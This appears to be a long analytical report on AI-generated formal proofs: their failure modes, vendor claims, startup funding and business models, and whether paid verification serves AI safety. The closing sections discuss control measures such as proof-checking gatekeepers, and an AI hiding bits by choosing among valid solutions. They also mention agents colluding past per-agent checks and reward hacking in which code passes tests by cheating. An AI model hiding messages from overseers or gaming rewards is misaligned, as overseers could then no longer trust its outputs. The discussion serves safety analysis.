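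Fonseca and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern. In unverified code, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. Proved code violates its stated property only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide the first. This protection is weaker if the same AI model writes both the program and the specification.

A dispute over libcrux, a newer library from Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, tests the defenders' argument. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* criticized Cryspen, which it calls CE Labs, for advertising "the highest level of assurance" and listed several bugs. Bhargavan replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and said that Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to be more precise.

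*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) has since described 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal's messaging protocol. The other four are in the specifications and proofs. For example, one specification contains a wrong constant, and another omits a step of the algorithm. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software and is a party to the dispute, but the errors are specific enough for others to check.

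Just under a third of the bugs in each study (five of the 16 from 2017 and four of Kobeissi's 13) were in specifications, proofs or verification tools. Neither sample is random, but the defenders seem to be right about where most bugs are. The remaining third should worry buyers more than its size suggests, because an error in the specification or the tools removes the reason to trust the proof, while a bug in the interface code causes one failure.

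The defenders' reply also doesn't help a customer whose server has crashed. Customers run the whole product, and attackers can target the unproved part.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

A result can also be true but irrelevant to the user, as with Aristotle's solution to the easy version of Erdős problem 124. The phrase "hallucination-free" has obscured this problem before, in products that involved no proofs.

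In 2023 LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" from its AI research tool, and its competitor Thomson Reuters made similar claims. Their tools used retrieval, meaning that software searched a legal database and gave the documents it found to a language model to write the answer. This lets the model work from real texts instead of memory, but nothing in the process proves that the answer follows from them.

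*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 22 had a false premise and 30 were about simple facts. They put the questions to three legal tools and to OpenAI's GPT-4 between March and May 2024, then graded the answers by hand. A separate grader re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

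"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool hallucinated on a third. All three did better than GPT-4, which had no database to search.

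Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and the Westlaw tool about 42%. Ask Practical Law AI answered only 19% accurately because it often refused to answer or gave no sources, which makes its hallucination rate look better than it should. Its complete answers were about as likely to contain a hallucination as to be accurate. Amazon's measure of soundness can also look better than it should when a system often declines to answer.

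When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which someone else wrote the opinion. The citation was "hallucination-free", as advertised, only in the narrow sense that the link led to a genuine document.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in reading the study because the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products. The study's error rates also don't apply to Amazon's solver or to Lean, which reject invalid reasoning in a way that retrieval doesn't. "Hallucination" had no fixed meaning either. Thomson Reuters executives used it once for made-up cases and laws, and once for any plausible but false answer. A vendor can therefore call almost any product hallucination-free by defining the term narrowly enough.

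### What advertising law asks of an accuracy figure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices to an AI accuracy figure. Workado sold a detector that was supposed to tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the detector was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic text. Its developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model only for academic writing, but its customers submitted marketing material.

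The FTC alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. Under the order, Workado may advertise how well its detectors work only if the claim is not misleading and the company has reliable evidence, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must also keep that evidence and notify customers. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. A similar requirement would help buyers of any AI product.

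The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the claims, and CyberScoop reports that the company did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing. The order applies only to Workado's detection products.

Still, the FTC's reasoning is a useful guide for companies that sell verification. A Lean file is excellent evidence for the exact theorem it proves, but the claim "Code, proven correct" needs evidence for everything a customer would take "correct" to mean. Claims like Amazon's "up to 99%" need results from tests on text like what customers will submit.

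### Questions for a vendor

The cases above suggest what a buyer should ask before paying for a guarantee:

- **What exact statement did you prove, and who wrote it?** The vendor should supply the formal version and a plain-English reading. A buyer can also ask which deliberate faults make the proof fail. Fonseca and colleagues exposed IronFleet's gap this way.
- **Is the proof about the program we will run?** It may instead cover a design, a translated model or a version for another processor. If so, the vendor should explain how it tests that the two agree.
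- **What does the proof assume about the network, disk, memory and other programs?** Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests such assumptions, the specification and the verification tools. It detects 13 of their 16 bugs.
- **Which parts of the product have no proof?** The answer should be a list of components. For lean-zip, it would have included the code that reads ZIP headers.
- **Can we run the check ourselves?** For Lean, Reservoir, the language's package directory, documents how to set up the comparator tool with a fixed theorem, a list of permitted axioms and an optional second kernel. The second kernel is off in the sample settings, so a buyer should ask for it. The buyer should also feed the checker a false statement and confirm that it fails.
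- **Do you repeat the proof after every change?** Bhargavan warns that verified code can lose its guarantee when somebody edits it.
- **Which of your figures did you prove, and which did you measure?** For a measured figure, the vendor should identify the test, the product version and what it counted as a success. It should also disclose how often the product gives no answer.
- **Who can correct a wrong rule or suspend the system?** Amer and colleagues recommend naming people with enough information, time and authority to do this. A person who merely approves each result is not enough.

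## Who pays for verified reasoning, and can specialist firms keep their lead?

Startups that sell machine-checked proofs appear to get most of their money from investors. Investors have valued Harmonic and Axiom at more than a billion dollars each, but neither company gave a revenue figure when it announced its funding. Older vendors have paying customers, especially in chip design. The startups' investors are betting that software teams will start buying proofs, as chip makers do, and will buy them from the startups rather than get them from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

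### Funding rounds

A dash in the table means that the announcement or report gives no figure or name.

| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Harmonic | $75 million | – | – |
| July 2025 | Harmonic | $100 million | $900 million | Kleiner Perkins |
| October 2025 | Axiom | $64 million | – | B Capital |
| November 2025 | Harmonic | $120 million | $1.45 billion | Ribbit Capital |
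| January 2026 | Theorem | $6 million | – | Khosla Ventures |
| March 2026 | Axiom | $200 million | $1.6 billion | Menlo Ventures |
| June 2026 | Pramaana Labs | $27 million | – | Khosla Ventures |
| October 2026 | &Truth | $70 million | – | – |
| November 2026 | Sequent | $2.2 million | – | Frachtis, Metaplanet |
| Undated | Imandra | $5 million | – | AlbionVC, IQ Capital, LiveOak Venture Partners |
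| Undated | Math Inc | – | – | – (Hack VC took part) |

Harmonic and Axiom raised $559 million of the $669 million in the table. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026) lists Harmonic's three rounds and names Nvidia's investment arm among the backers. Axiom announced that its second round raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, but Sacra's analyst profile, *Axiom Math*, gives only "more than $100 million" at $1.5 billion. The profile also reports that Axiom's valuation rose fivefold in a few months while the company had no revenue.

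Both billion-dollar valuations date from before October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, many with Lean code. The valuations therefore don't show what investors would pay for either firm now. KSL was still citing Harmonic's November 2025 valuation when Harmonic launched its code checker in late October.

Investors are still interested in the field, though. &Truth announced a $70 million seed round on October 29. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* lists the company's founders as Clark Barrett of Stanford, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore and Chris Hsu, a former investment executive. Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company estimates AI makes verification at least 100 times faster and its own software adds another factor of 100. Together,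 these speedups would reduce a working year of verification, or 1,800 hours, to about 11 minutes. &Truth published no benchmark results to support these estimates.

### What the vendors charge for

| Way of charging | Example | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fee | Harmonic | The amount of use, whatever the result |
| Cloud feature | Amazon | Checks, as one part of a larger cloud service |
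| Fixed-term license | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | The right to run a tool, often with a limit on simultaneous jobs |
| Marketplace sale | Imandra | Software that runs in the customer's own cloud account |
| Expert services | Galois | Specialists' time and the results they deliver |
| Public contract | Math Inc | Research and development for a government agency |

Larger customers can negotiate an enterprise price with Harmonic, while others pay by usage. An attempt to prove a hard property may use a lot of computing and still end as "unresolved", and the customer presumably pays for that too. Charging only for completed proofs would avoid this, but it would reward a vendor for choosing easy properties. Harmonic's Aristotle can suggest properties, so a customer paying per proof could be charged for hundreds of unnecessary ones.

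If a bank chooses to run its chatbot on AWS because of the answer checker, Amazon also earns money from the chatbot's computing and storage. It could therefore sell the checks cheaply for years, which a startup selling only checks could not afford to do.

Startups can also sell through the large cloud providers. Imandra now offers its capital markets tools on Microsoft's marketplace, where a bank can pay with money it has already committed to the Azure cloud, under a contract its lawyers have already approved. The software runs as a virtual machine in the bank's own Azure account, so source code and data stay there. This removes some of the delay in selling to a regulated firm, but the listing doesn't show how many firms have bought the product.

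Axiom plans to combine two of these pricing methods. According to Sacra, it would sell annual licenses for the core engine, plus credits for the computing each proof uses.

Math Inc has government support. In *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, a post for the investor Hack VC, Dahme mentions early work with Galois and the research organization RAND, and with DARPA under a fast-track government contract. Dahme reports that HACMS, a similar earlier DARPA program, led to more than $100 million in later contracts for its suppliers. Such contracts can keep a company going for years, but they pay for research that an agency wants, so they are weak evidence that ordinary software teams will pay for the product.

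### Who is known to have paid?

Sequent, a London company, is one of the smallest startups and the clearest example of one with a paying customer. Its tool, Alan, takes safety rules in plain language and searches for proofs that a program obeys them. HOL4, a proof assistant that uses no AI, checks the proofs. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe* that the cryptocurrency exchange Curve has become Sequent's first paying customer.

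Curve had a strong reason to buy. In 2023, attackers took more than $60 million from Curve and other projects by exploiting a flaw in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts. Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads Vyper and had accidentally introduced the flaw in 2021. Alan has now proved that, for one type of Curve trading pool, no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set limit from depositors. Curve can have Sequent repeat the proof whenever the code changes, which could turn a single job into regular income for Sequent.

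Blockchain companies appear often in this market. After being attacked in 2023, Euler bought a proof from Certora, and Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, finds it "shocking" how many people use the company's free Lean tools for blockchain work (Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*). A smart contract holds money directly, attackers can often read its code, and a theft is hard to reverse, so the buyer can compare the price of a proof with the amount at risk. That comparison is harder for most software, so sales to blockchain companies may not predict sales to hospitals or manufacturers.

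Theorem has a more ordinary example, although the customer is anonymous. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* describes a company with a 1,500-page specification and an old program that crashed, leaked memory and read data at 10 megabits per second, when the company needed 1 gigabit. Theorem's system wrote 16,000 lines of new code, which the customer put into use without reading. Instead, it relied on an executable specification of a few hundred lines and on software that compared the new program with that specification.

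The customer here wanted a program that ran 100 times faster, and verification made it safe to accept one. Harmonic's work on LibTomMath, in which Aristotle proved that faster code met the same specification, could appeal to similar buyers. Companies may be more willing to pay for speed than for protection against a bug that might never hurt them.

For the other firms, the public evidence is thinner:

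- **Harmonic** names the chip company Tensordyne and the DIII-D fusion facility as users, but *Aristotle*, its product page, doesn't state whether they pay or how much.
- **Imandra** gives no revenue for its supervision of European exchanges and doesn't name them.
- **Pramaana Labs** is building checkers for tax, medicine, cybersecurity and financial compliance. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) names advisers and investors but no customers. The company plans a separate system for each use, with experts overseeing it, so each new market will probably be expensive to enter.
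- **&Truth** had only just come out of secrecy in October and had announced no customers.

### Why the mathematics companies moved to code and chips

Before Axiom's first round closed, The Information reported that Hong had told potential investors the company would sell to hedge funds and quantitative traders, who need quick answers to hard mathematical problems. By March 2026 the plan had changed. *Axiom Math and the Founders Who Work at the Frontier*, a post by Axiom investor Madrona, describes the new $200 million as funding for verification and AI-generated code as the main problem to solve. Harmonic followed in October with its tools for C and Verilog.

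Mathematicians are good at showing what a system can do, but there are few of them and they have small budgets. Harmonic and Axiom both give them free tools. Software and chip companies have much larger budgets and already spend heavily on finding mistakes. The American Institute of Physics calls code checking "a potentially lucrative service" in its introduction to an interview with Axiom's Ken Ono, who owns shares in the company.

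Mathematics still helps these companies build their products. Lean checks proofs about programs in the same way as proofs about prime numbers, so a system that has learned to write mathematical proofs has a head start on verifying code. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* reports that Axiom's system proved 187 of 189 tasks on VERINA, the code-verification benchmark on which Harmonic had reported 96.8%. This is better evidence that Axiom can move into code than its perfect score on the Putnam competition. But Latent Space compares the result with 4.9% for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, so the comparison doesn't show how far ahead Axiom is of current models. The benchmark also can't distinguish between Axiom and Harmonic, because both score close to 100%.

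Chips are the easier market to enter, because engineers already pay for formal tools and a bug in a manufactured chip is expensive. Hong has called hardware verification a "killer app", and Axiom has tried its prover on circuits that standard formal tools could not verify. A startup only has to show that its tool is better or cheaper than the existing ones. But those tools come from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which have their own AI agents and long relationships with chip makers.

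With software, the startups first have to persuade most buyers that they need proofs. Dahme models Math Inc on Cadence, whose tools check chip designs before they go to the factory, and hopes it will become a similar checkpoint for AI-written software. But Dahme admits that no general rule requires software to be verified, and that companies can still release it and fix it later. Dahme calls the expectation that this will change "the central bet".

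### Do investors have a good case for a lasting lead?

Menlo Ventures argues that language models produce plausible output rather than provably correct output, and that this is "architectural", so the next generation of models won't fix it (SiliconANGLE). If this is right, it is a reason to buy proofs, but not to buy them from Axiom in particular, because a language model from any company can write a Lean proof, and Lean's free kernel will reject the proof if it is wrong.

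Dahme makes a more specific argument about Math Inc. Dahme says that although competition problems are becoming easy for everyone, proofs of hundreds of thousands of lines are much harder to produce, and each one adds to a private library that helps train a better system. The main evidence is Gauss's 200,000-line proof of the sphere-packing theorems in early 2026. Dahme writes that no humans were "in the loop", but this omits the human team's groundwork for dimension 8.

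This lead did not last long. Liehr and colleagues recall needing special workflows and add-on tools when they began translating their own papers into Lean in February and March 2026. By November they considered these largely unnecessary. They write that their basic prompts for general-purpose models now work for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on Lean's main library and the paper itself.

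Hong has argued that large laboratories are unreliable competitors because they keep abandoning formal mathematics. In the Madrona interview, Hong describes early projects at Google, OpenAI and Meta that produced good papers and then lost support or staff. A startup that works only on formal mathematics can keep going. In mid-2026, Hong suggested to Latent Space that the leading laboratories were still not training their models to write Lean proofs directly.

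The laboratories soon produced Lean proofs on a very large scale. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean-checked proofs of another famous conjecture within hours of each other. That conjecture, open since 1979, concerns VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of the classes in the P versus NP problem (*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine).

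These results are a serious problem for a company whose main claim is that it can do mathematics in Lean, because the large laboratories now also offer hard theorems with machine-checked proofs. In the spring, Ono welcomed a result from OpenAI but described Axiom's work as "complementary, but different", because Axiom paired readable papers with Lean proofs (Axios). In October OpenAI released 722 papers, and according to Xena about 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The pairing is clearly useful, but Axiom is no longer the only company providing it.

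Axiom can still match the laboratories in scale. Its proof of the classification of finite simple groups has 43.1 million lines, two and a half times as many as the Riemann proof. But length is a poor measure of a lead. Five days after the original Riemann proof, a 76,000-line version appeared that is less than a two-hundredth as long. Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the shorter version also passes.

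Anthropic's work with Theorem threatens the code business more directly than the Riemann proof does, because Claude proved security properties of 123 real libraries. Theorem's founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, co-wrote Anthropic's report. A small company gains experience and publicity from such a partnership, but Anthropic also learns how to do the work. It could later offer verification as a feature of Claude Code, as Amazon does with its cloud.

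### Free checkers and private proofs

No company can charge much for checking a finished proof, because Lean and its kernel are free, and so is Axiom's AXLE. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, is both a vice president at AWS and chief architect of the nonprofit that develops Lean (Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). The startups therefore depend on software whose lead designer works for one of their largest potential competitors. Lean is open source, so the startups can't own it, but Amazon couldn't easily take it away from them.

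A vendor could try to keep its proofs private. Dahme expects Math Inc to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing a customer that a valid proof exists without revealing it. This would protect the company's library from copying. The customer would still need to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, and trust that the cryptography enforces the same rules as a strict Lean check.

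Other companies are sharing their libraries. &Truth plans to make its basic libraries open source, and Axiom offers its 16-million-line Stacks Project library for others to build on. Open libraries attract users and let outsiders find mistakes, but they also weaken the argument that a growing private library will keep competitors away.

### What a general-purpose model doesn't supply

The specialists have a better case when they sell the tools around a model. Harmonic's compiler turns C and Verilog into Lean without using AI. A large laboratory could build one too, but it would have to define what every construct in each language means, test those definitions and keep them up to date. Customers may pay for that work even if proof-searching models become a commodity.

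Some research supports this. In Ding and colleagues' tests on chip designs, an OpenAI model proved on average more than twice the share of target assertions with their specialized tools than with OpenAI's own coding agent. In mathematics, however, Google DeepMind's elaborate agent solved no more Erdős problems than a much simpler program. Specialized tools seem to help more with industrial systems than with theorems, which favors companies that moved from mathematics to industrial systems.

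A vendor whose tools work with any model gains when the large laboratories improve their models. Imandra lets customers choose the language model, and Hong reports that people use AXLE with many models, including those of Axiom's competitors. Harmonic and Axiom also train their own models, so they have to keep spending on models that Anthropic or OpenAI may overtake.

Aristotle can also run on the customer's own servers. This advantage matters less to customers who already trust a large cloud provider with their code, since they can usually use a leading model on that provider's cloud.

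Integration could be harder to copy. Aristotle can check code on every change, and Imandra supports the message formats and contract languages that financial firms use. Changing vendors would be slow for a bank that has written hundreds of properties in one vendor's language and built its approval process around the results. But AI may also make switching faster by translating the properties into another system.

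A valid proof doesn't need an independent author, so a specialist's independence from the model's maker is a weaker selling point than it seems. Sergey of &Truth argues that trust should rest on proof anyone can check, "not any company's word, including ours". If Claude writes a program and a correct proof, a customer can recheck the proof without trusting Anthropic. Independence does matter for the specification and the translation, where the same model could misunderstand the requirement twice and produce a proof that hides the mistake. A specialist should therefore be able to charge for deciding what to prove and for checking that the formal statement means what the customer intended. Much of that work requires experts, so it grows more slowly than a software business and makes a billion-dollar valuation harder to justify.

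### The sales that would settle the question

If a buyer valued Axiom at ten times its annual revenue, the company would need revenue of $160 million a year to justify its $1.6 billion valuation. At an illustrative $200,000 a year per customer, that means about 800 customers. So far there are only a few named users and one paying cryptocurrency exchange, although the code products are very new.

Renewals would be better evidence of a lasting lead than first sales, because many companies will pay to try a new AI tool, some mainly to learn about it. If customers renew at a similar price after a stronger general-purpose model comes out, they are probably paying for something the model doesn't provide. If prices fall sharply with each new model, customers were paying for a temporary lead.

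Customers could also give two teams the same code, properties and budget, with one using the specialist's product and the other using a general coding agent with free or existing proof tools. The second option is already cheap for easier properties. At secunet, Philipp needed about €150 in language-model fees and 16 hours of supervision for three modules. A specialist has to cost less than that or prove something more valuable.

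It also matters whether customers want proofs or mainly want to find bugs. Tensordyne's published example is about finding bugs, and Tolmach and Klaus note that formal models are useful for testing and generating code even before a proof is complete. A customer who mainly wants to find bugs can choose among many AI tools, most of which don't prove anything. Demand for proofs would be clearer if buyers refused software without a proof, or if insurers charged less for code that had been proved correct.

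Courts or governments may impose such requirements before customers do. Gross, who sells verification, told VentureBeat that it has become cheap enough that leaving it out of critical systems "might be considered gross negligence", though no court appears to have taken this view. Dahme expects the public sector to act first. A law requiring proofs would help everyone who can produce them, including the large laboratories. The specialists would gain much more from a rule requiring someone other than the AI's maker to write or approve the specification.

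## Does what customers pay for serve AI safety?

Customers buy proofs to protect their own money and products. This also serves AI safety when a proof makes widely used software harder to attack, or lets people use an AI's work without trusting the AI. Customers' interests differ from those of AI safety when the important property is hard to state, or when the people at risk aren't the ones paying. That would be true of many harms that worry AI safety researchers, such as an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes human control.

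### What "guaranteed safe AI" requires

Seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out what they want from provable safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk to accept.
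- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The world model is the most unusual of the three. Suppose an AI helps run a power grid and sends an instruction to open a switch. A verifier can prove without a world model that the instruction has the right format and comes from an authorized system, but it needs a model of the grid to prove that no hospital will lose power.

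The table compares some of the products with this proposal. The last row is a research project, included because it has all three components.

| Product or project | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's answer checker | None | Rules from a customer's document | SMT solver |
| Amazon's gateway for AI agents | None | Rules about permitted requests | Software that applies the rules to each request |
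| Harmonic's Aristotle for C | None beyond the program and its memory | Properties that the user states or approves | Lean's kernel |
| Imandra's exchange products | A model of the trading venue, but not of the wider market | Properties such as a consistent ranking of orders | ImandraX |
| Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu | The motion of two aircraft | No near-collisions | Exhaustive search of the model |

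The products mainly supply the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and rate a formal proof at 9 or higher. They grade specifications from 0 to 7, where 7 would cover everything people might want in every situation. Most customers buy roughly what that scale places at level 3, which is handwritten rules for limited properties that are easy to formalize.

Even for ordinary code, a commercial prover is only one part of verification. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how they verified cryptographic software. Open tools translated the code into Lean, and separate libraries supplied the mathematical specifications. Harmonic's Aristotle and a rival prover, Aleph, then searched for proofs.

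### Does cheaper proof make systems safer from attack?

AI now finds security flaws faster than people fix them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Proofs could help because they rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

This could also help contain AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, and that limits on data leaving a system cannot be bypassed. The same protections would make it harder to steal a powerful model.

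There is some evidence that verified software resists attack. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components in DARPA's HACMS program, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports more mixed results on one blockchain. Formal verification caught problems in the design of one feature but missed a problem where the code differed from the proved model. For another feature, a proof about the code itself exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

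Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, welcomes verified software but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it can't replace work on AI safety. This seems right, because secure software makes it harder for a dangerous AI to break into other systems but doesn't stop the AI from deceiving its users.

### Using an AI without trusting it

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, wants a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. The AI would have to submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would let the solution through only if the proof is valid. Amazon's gateway for agents is similar but simpler, because it checks requests against rules and doesn't require proofs.

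Kong and colleagues argue that such checking makes sense when people can state the constraints, checking takes little computation compared with solving the problem, and violations have serious consequences. Sudoku and factory scheduling easily meet the first two conditions. Advice to a patient fails the first, because nobody can write down exactly what makes it harmful.

A valid solution could carry a hidden message. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, an AI can send ten bits of information by choosing among them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Customers have little reason to pay for this protection, because any valid schedule gets their parcels delivered.

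Max Tegmark, another co-author, would avoid deploying the most powerful neural networks at all. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he proposes using them to write ordinary programs with proofs, then running only the programs. In tests by Tegmark's team, AI produced both the program and the proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. Hatfield-Dodds objects that explicit programs won't match neural networks at what the networks do best, so people will keep deploying the networks. A tool that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent, because someone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer.

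Translation remains a problem for all these schemes. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models translating English into a planning language got the syntax right more than 90% of the time but the meaning right only 25% to 34% of the time. A gatekeeper that enforces a mistranslated rule gives false reassurance. The survey also notes that checking each agent separately can miss collusion between agents.

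### Who pays for the shared tools?

Sales of verification products could support free tools that safety researchers also use. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* announces a gift to the nonprofit that develops Lean. The donation is useful, but it is only about 0.1% of what Harmonic has raised from investors, so it is weak evidence that sales will pay for shared tools.

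Public money has so far been more important. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) moved £18 million from training specialized AI systems to work on open-source verification tools, according to Ammann, who directs the program. &Truth may also contribute to AI safety. Kim reports that its investors include funders of AI safety and that it is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit. One of its founders, Clark Barrett, co-wrote the 2024 paper.

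### Why customers may buy the wrong guarantees

Companies pay to prevent losses they would bear themselves. The exchange Curve bought a proof that protects its depositors, and chip makers want to avoid replacing faulty chips. A company whose AI could help someone make a weapon would bear only part of the resulting harm, so it has less reason to pay for a proof that helps prevent it.

Customers also favor properties that are easy to state. In robotics, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) finds that speed limits and boundaries on where a machine may go are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. Dalrymple and colleagues list several narrow properties that would still help with AI safety, such as AI hardware working only in approved places or letting its operators shut it down remotely. These are easier to specify than "never cause harm", but someone still has to be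 willing to pay for them.

Most buyers also can't judge a specification. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market. Suppose a thorough guarantee, with a carefully reviewed specification, costs a vendor $80,000 to produce and is worth $100,000 to the buyer. A weak guarantee costs $10,000 and is worth $20,000. Both come with valid proofs, and buyers can't tell them apart.

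If half the guarantees on sale are thorough, the average one is worth $60,000, so buyers won't pay more than that. Vendors would lose $20,000 on each thorough guarantee at that price, so they stop selling them. Once buyers realize that only weak guarantees are left, the price falls to $20,000. In this example, thorough guarantees survive only if they make up at least three-quarters of the market.

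Even if proofs become cheaper, vendors may still make more money from weak guarantees. If the cost of a thorough guarantee fell to $50,000, a vendor could sell it for $60,000 and make $10,000. The vendor would make $50,000 by selling a weak guarantee for the same $60,000 if it cost only $10,000 to produce.

Akerlof's argument depends on buyers remaining unable to judge quality, but chip engineers often write their own assertions, and software buyers can plant faults to test a specification. Vendors also lose customers when a product they verified fails. The threat of losing customers works well against common failures but poorly against rare disasters, because a weak guarantee against a disaster can look perfect for years.

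Vendors can make comparison harder by choosing what to measure. A checker can raise its score on Amazon's soundness measure by withholding approval, and Imandra used its own product's answers as the answer key for its benchmark. A buyer who compared these figures would learn little about which specification was better.

### Proof checking as a training reward

Automatic checking also helps developers build more capable AI, because they can use Lean to reward a model for correct proofs without a human grader. This is part of the companies' business plan. Harmonic trains Aristotle this way in pursuit of "mathematical superintelligence". Madrona, an investor in Axiom, titled its interview with Axiom's chief executive "AGI Needs Formal Reasoning", where AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. People who think AI capabilities are already advancing too fast could reasonably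 see this use of automatic checking as a drawback.

Proponents answer that proofs are a safer training reward than tests. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the Safeguarded AI program, explains that code can pass its tests by cheating, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple hopes that leading AI companies will train their models on ARIA's open tools. The reward is still only as good as the specification. For example, a model could satisfy Harmonic's limit on reply length by writing code that returns nothing.

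The 2024 paper also argued that developers could limit the danger by training a prover only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker. Such a system would know little about the world and have no way to act in it. The leading companies have used general models instead. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its agents ran on a general-purpose research model, so the safety argument for an isolated prover doesn't apply to those agents.

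A more convincing reply is that the startups probably make little difference to AI capabilities. ARIA stopped its plan to train specialized systems because it expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. If that is right, Harmonic and Axiom aren't speeding up the leading companies much. Their provers would also be less valuable for safety, because safety researchers could use general models instead.

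### Can a proof cover harm in the physical world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, August 2024) argues that proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Its main example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check the computer's software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

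Safety is even harder to verify in biology. The 2024 paper proposes an AI that could verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

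Proponents have given two different answers. Commenting on Ammann's reply to critics, Omohundro says that a biosafety board would write a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. Omohundro adds that the machine was never meant to work out which sequences are safe. This plan is much more feasible, but biological safety then depends on the board's judgment, which the proof only enforces. The plan also differs from the proposal in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote.

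Ammann defends the more ambitious version. A model can leave many details uncertain and still be sound, meaning everything it implies is true. For example, it might establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, but a cautious customer might accept that. However, it wouldn't cover another of Dickson's examples, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell.

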